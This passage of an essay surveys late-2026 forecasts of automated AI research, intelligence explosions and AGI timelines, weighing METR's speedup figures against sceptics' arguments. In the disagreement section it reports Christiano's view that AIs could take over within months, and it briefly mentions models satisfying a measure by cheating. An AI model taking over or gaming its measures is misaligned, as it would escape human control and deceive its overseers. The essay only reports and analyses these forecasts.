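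Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR's report found that it was, at least at Anthropic, so one of his reasons no longer holds. But AI can make research 1.7 times as fast and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating once the easier discoveries run out. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises a related argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more research money than the last. *β* describes these rising costs, so every estimate of *r* already allows for them. Rising costs would stop an explosion only if discoveries got harder more quickly than AI added researchers. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes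 that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

### Would better AI researchers produce general AI?

METR measured progress on tasks with clear goals, and AI research could speed up on those while work that is hard to judge improves slowly. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, replies that AI research has plenty of measures that are both general and easy to check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also points out that inventions in AI tend to be useful beyond the tasks they were developed for. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods now help in many other fields.

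Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, thinks this skips most of the work of making AGI, which is defining the measure to be improved so that a model cannot satisfy it by cheating. METR's November tests give her some support. Designing a useful AI evaluation takes a very similar skill, and no model managed it, though the newest ones came close.

Much of AI's progress has also come from better training data, and improving data might be harder to automate than improving algorithms. Ho and Whitfill say an explosion would look less likely if data quality explains most software progress. A study Patel paid for compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. Patel doesn't think this helps the sceptics, because most of the gains came from better ways to filter text and generate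 artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in anything else, so automated researchers might be able to do it too.

That is a reasonable answer for the general first stage of training. It is less convincing for a job like video editing for Patel, where a good result depends on taste and nobody has written down what the editor knows. Better learning methods might let an AI pick that up from a few weeks of watching, as a new employee does. The forecast that AGI will follow quickly after automated research depends heavily on someone discovering such methods, and nobody can yet measure how close that discovery is.

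### One company's numbers

Smith points out that METR relied on Anthropic's own index and private data, so readers have to guess how much of its report to believe. The November forecast has the same weakness because it starts from METR's estimate, and one of its methods also extends Anthropic's ratings of its own automation. The similar dates therefore do not independently confirm one another. If Anthropic's index overstates recent progress, several of the dates will be too early.

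According to GovAI, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Naam and others use OpenAI's internal data to argue that AI can still automate only short pieces of research. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model may often succeed at tasks that take days and still fail at short ones too often to be left unsupervised. Such a model could help a company a lot, but the company would not want to replace its researchers with it.

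### How far forecasters disagree

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave one of the most alarming forecasts of November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, he predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Saying that a takeover could happen in that time doesn't mean he expects one. But an AI able to take over would need to be extremely capable, so he must see a serious chance of something at least close to AGI in 2027.

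Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed AI down and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He points out that in a process that feeds on itself, small differences in acceleration become large differences in timing. That is a good reason to give wide ranges of dates, and it makes his position easier to defend than a confident prediction of 2027, given how much depends on one uncertain estimate.

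The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. After its timelines lengthened substantially in December 2025, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had calculated that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. Forecasts that shift by years within months are not precise, though the group does revise them in both directions when the evidence changes.

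Most other forecasters have done worse because they were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen would have done quite well. These results count against a confident prediction that AGI is decades away. They are less useful for judging predictions about 2027, because forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics and coding did not necessarily underestimate it in everything else.

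The philosopher Dan Williams shares many of the sceptics' doubts, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that their best objections concern the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. These objections might show that AI will improve itself more slowly, or end up more uneven, than the keenest forecasters think. He thinks none of them is decisive, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that forecasts of short timelines may be right. This fits the evidence on *r*, which is compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown.

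Noah Smith doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he said he was agnostic about whether one would happen, and that AI would probably soon be far better than people at most or all things even without one. He is right as far as forecasting AGI goes, because steady progress at the current pace could reach it within a few years. An explosion would matter more for how much time people had to react.

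### What to look for in 2027

A second measurement of the pace at Anthropic, or a first one at another company, would be very informative. If AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November, the added speed rose from 20% to 70%, a 3.5-fold increase in six months. At that rate, AI would be making progress about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. A figure near that would strongly favour Lifland and colleagues. If the speedup were still about 1.7-fold, the acceleration of 2026 would look more like a one-time increase, which is closer to what Naam's argument implies.

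Better data on efficiency would help settle whether an explosion is possible. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. AI companies could also test the effect of a chip shortage more directly now, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much those with small budgets still discover.

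Tests outside AI research would show whether the gains carry over to other work. If models improve much faster at coding and mathematics in 2027, but their scores on whole freelance projects or the daily work of Epoch AI's staff rise no faster than before, AGI might still be some years away even with a Superhuman AI Researcher. If scores in all these areas start rising much faster, Patel's argument will look much stronger.

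Some of the forecasts can also be checked when their dates pass. The twelve months in Christiano's warning end in November 2027. If AI companies still depend on their best human researchers at the end of that year, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the milestone they were most confident of. These checks don't apply if governments or the companies deliberately slow development, because all of these forecasts assume that they won't.
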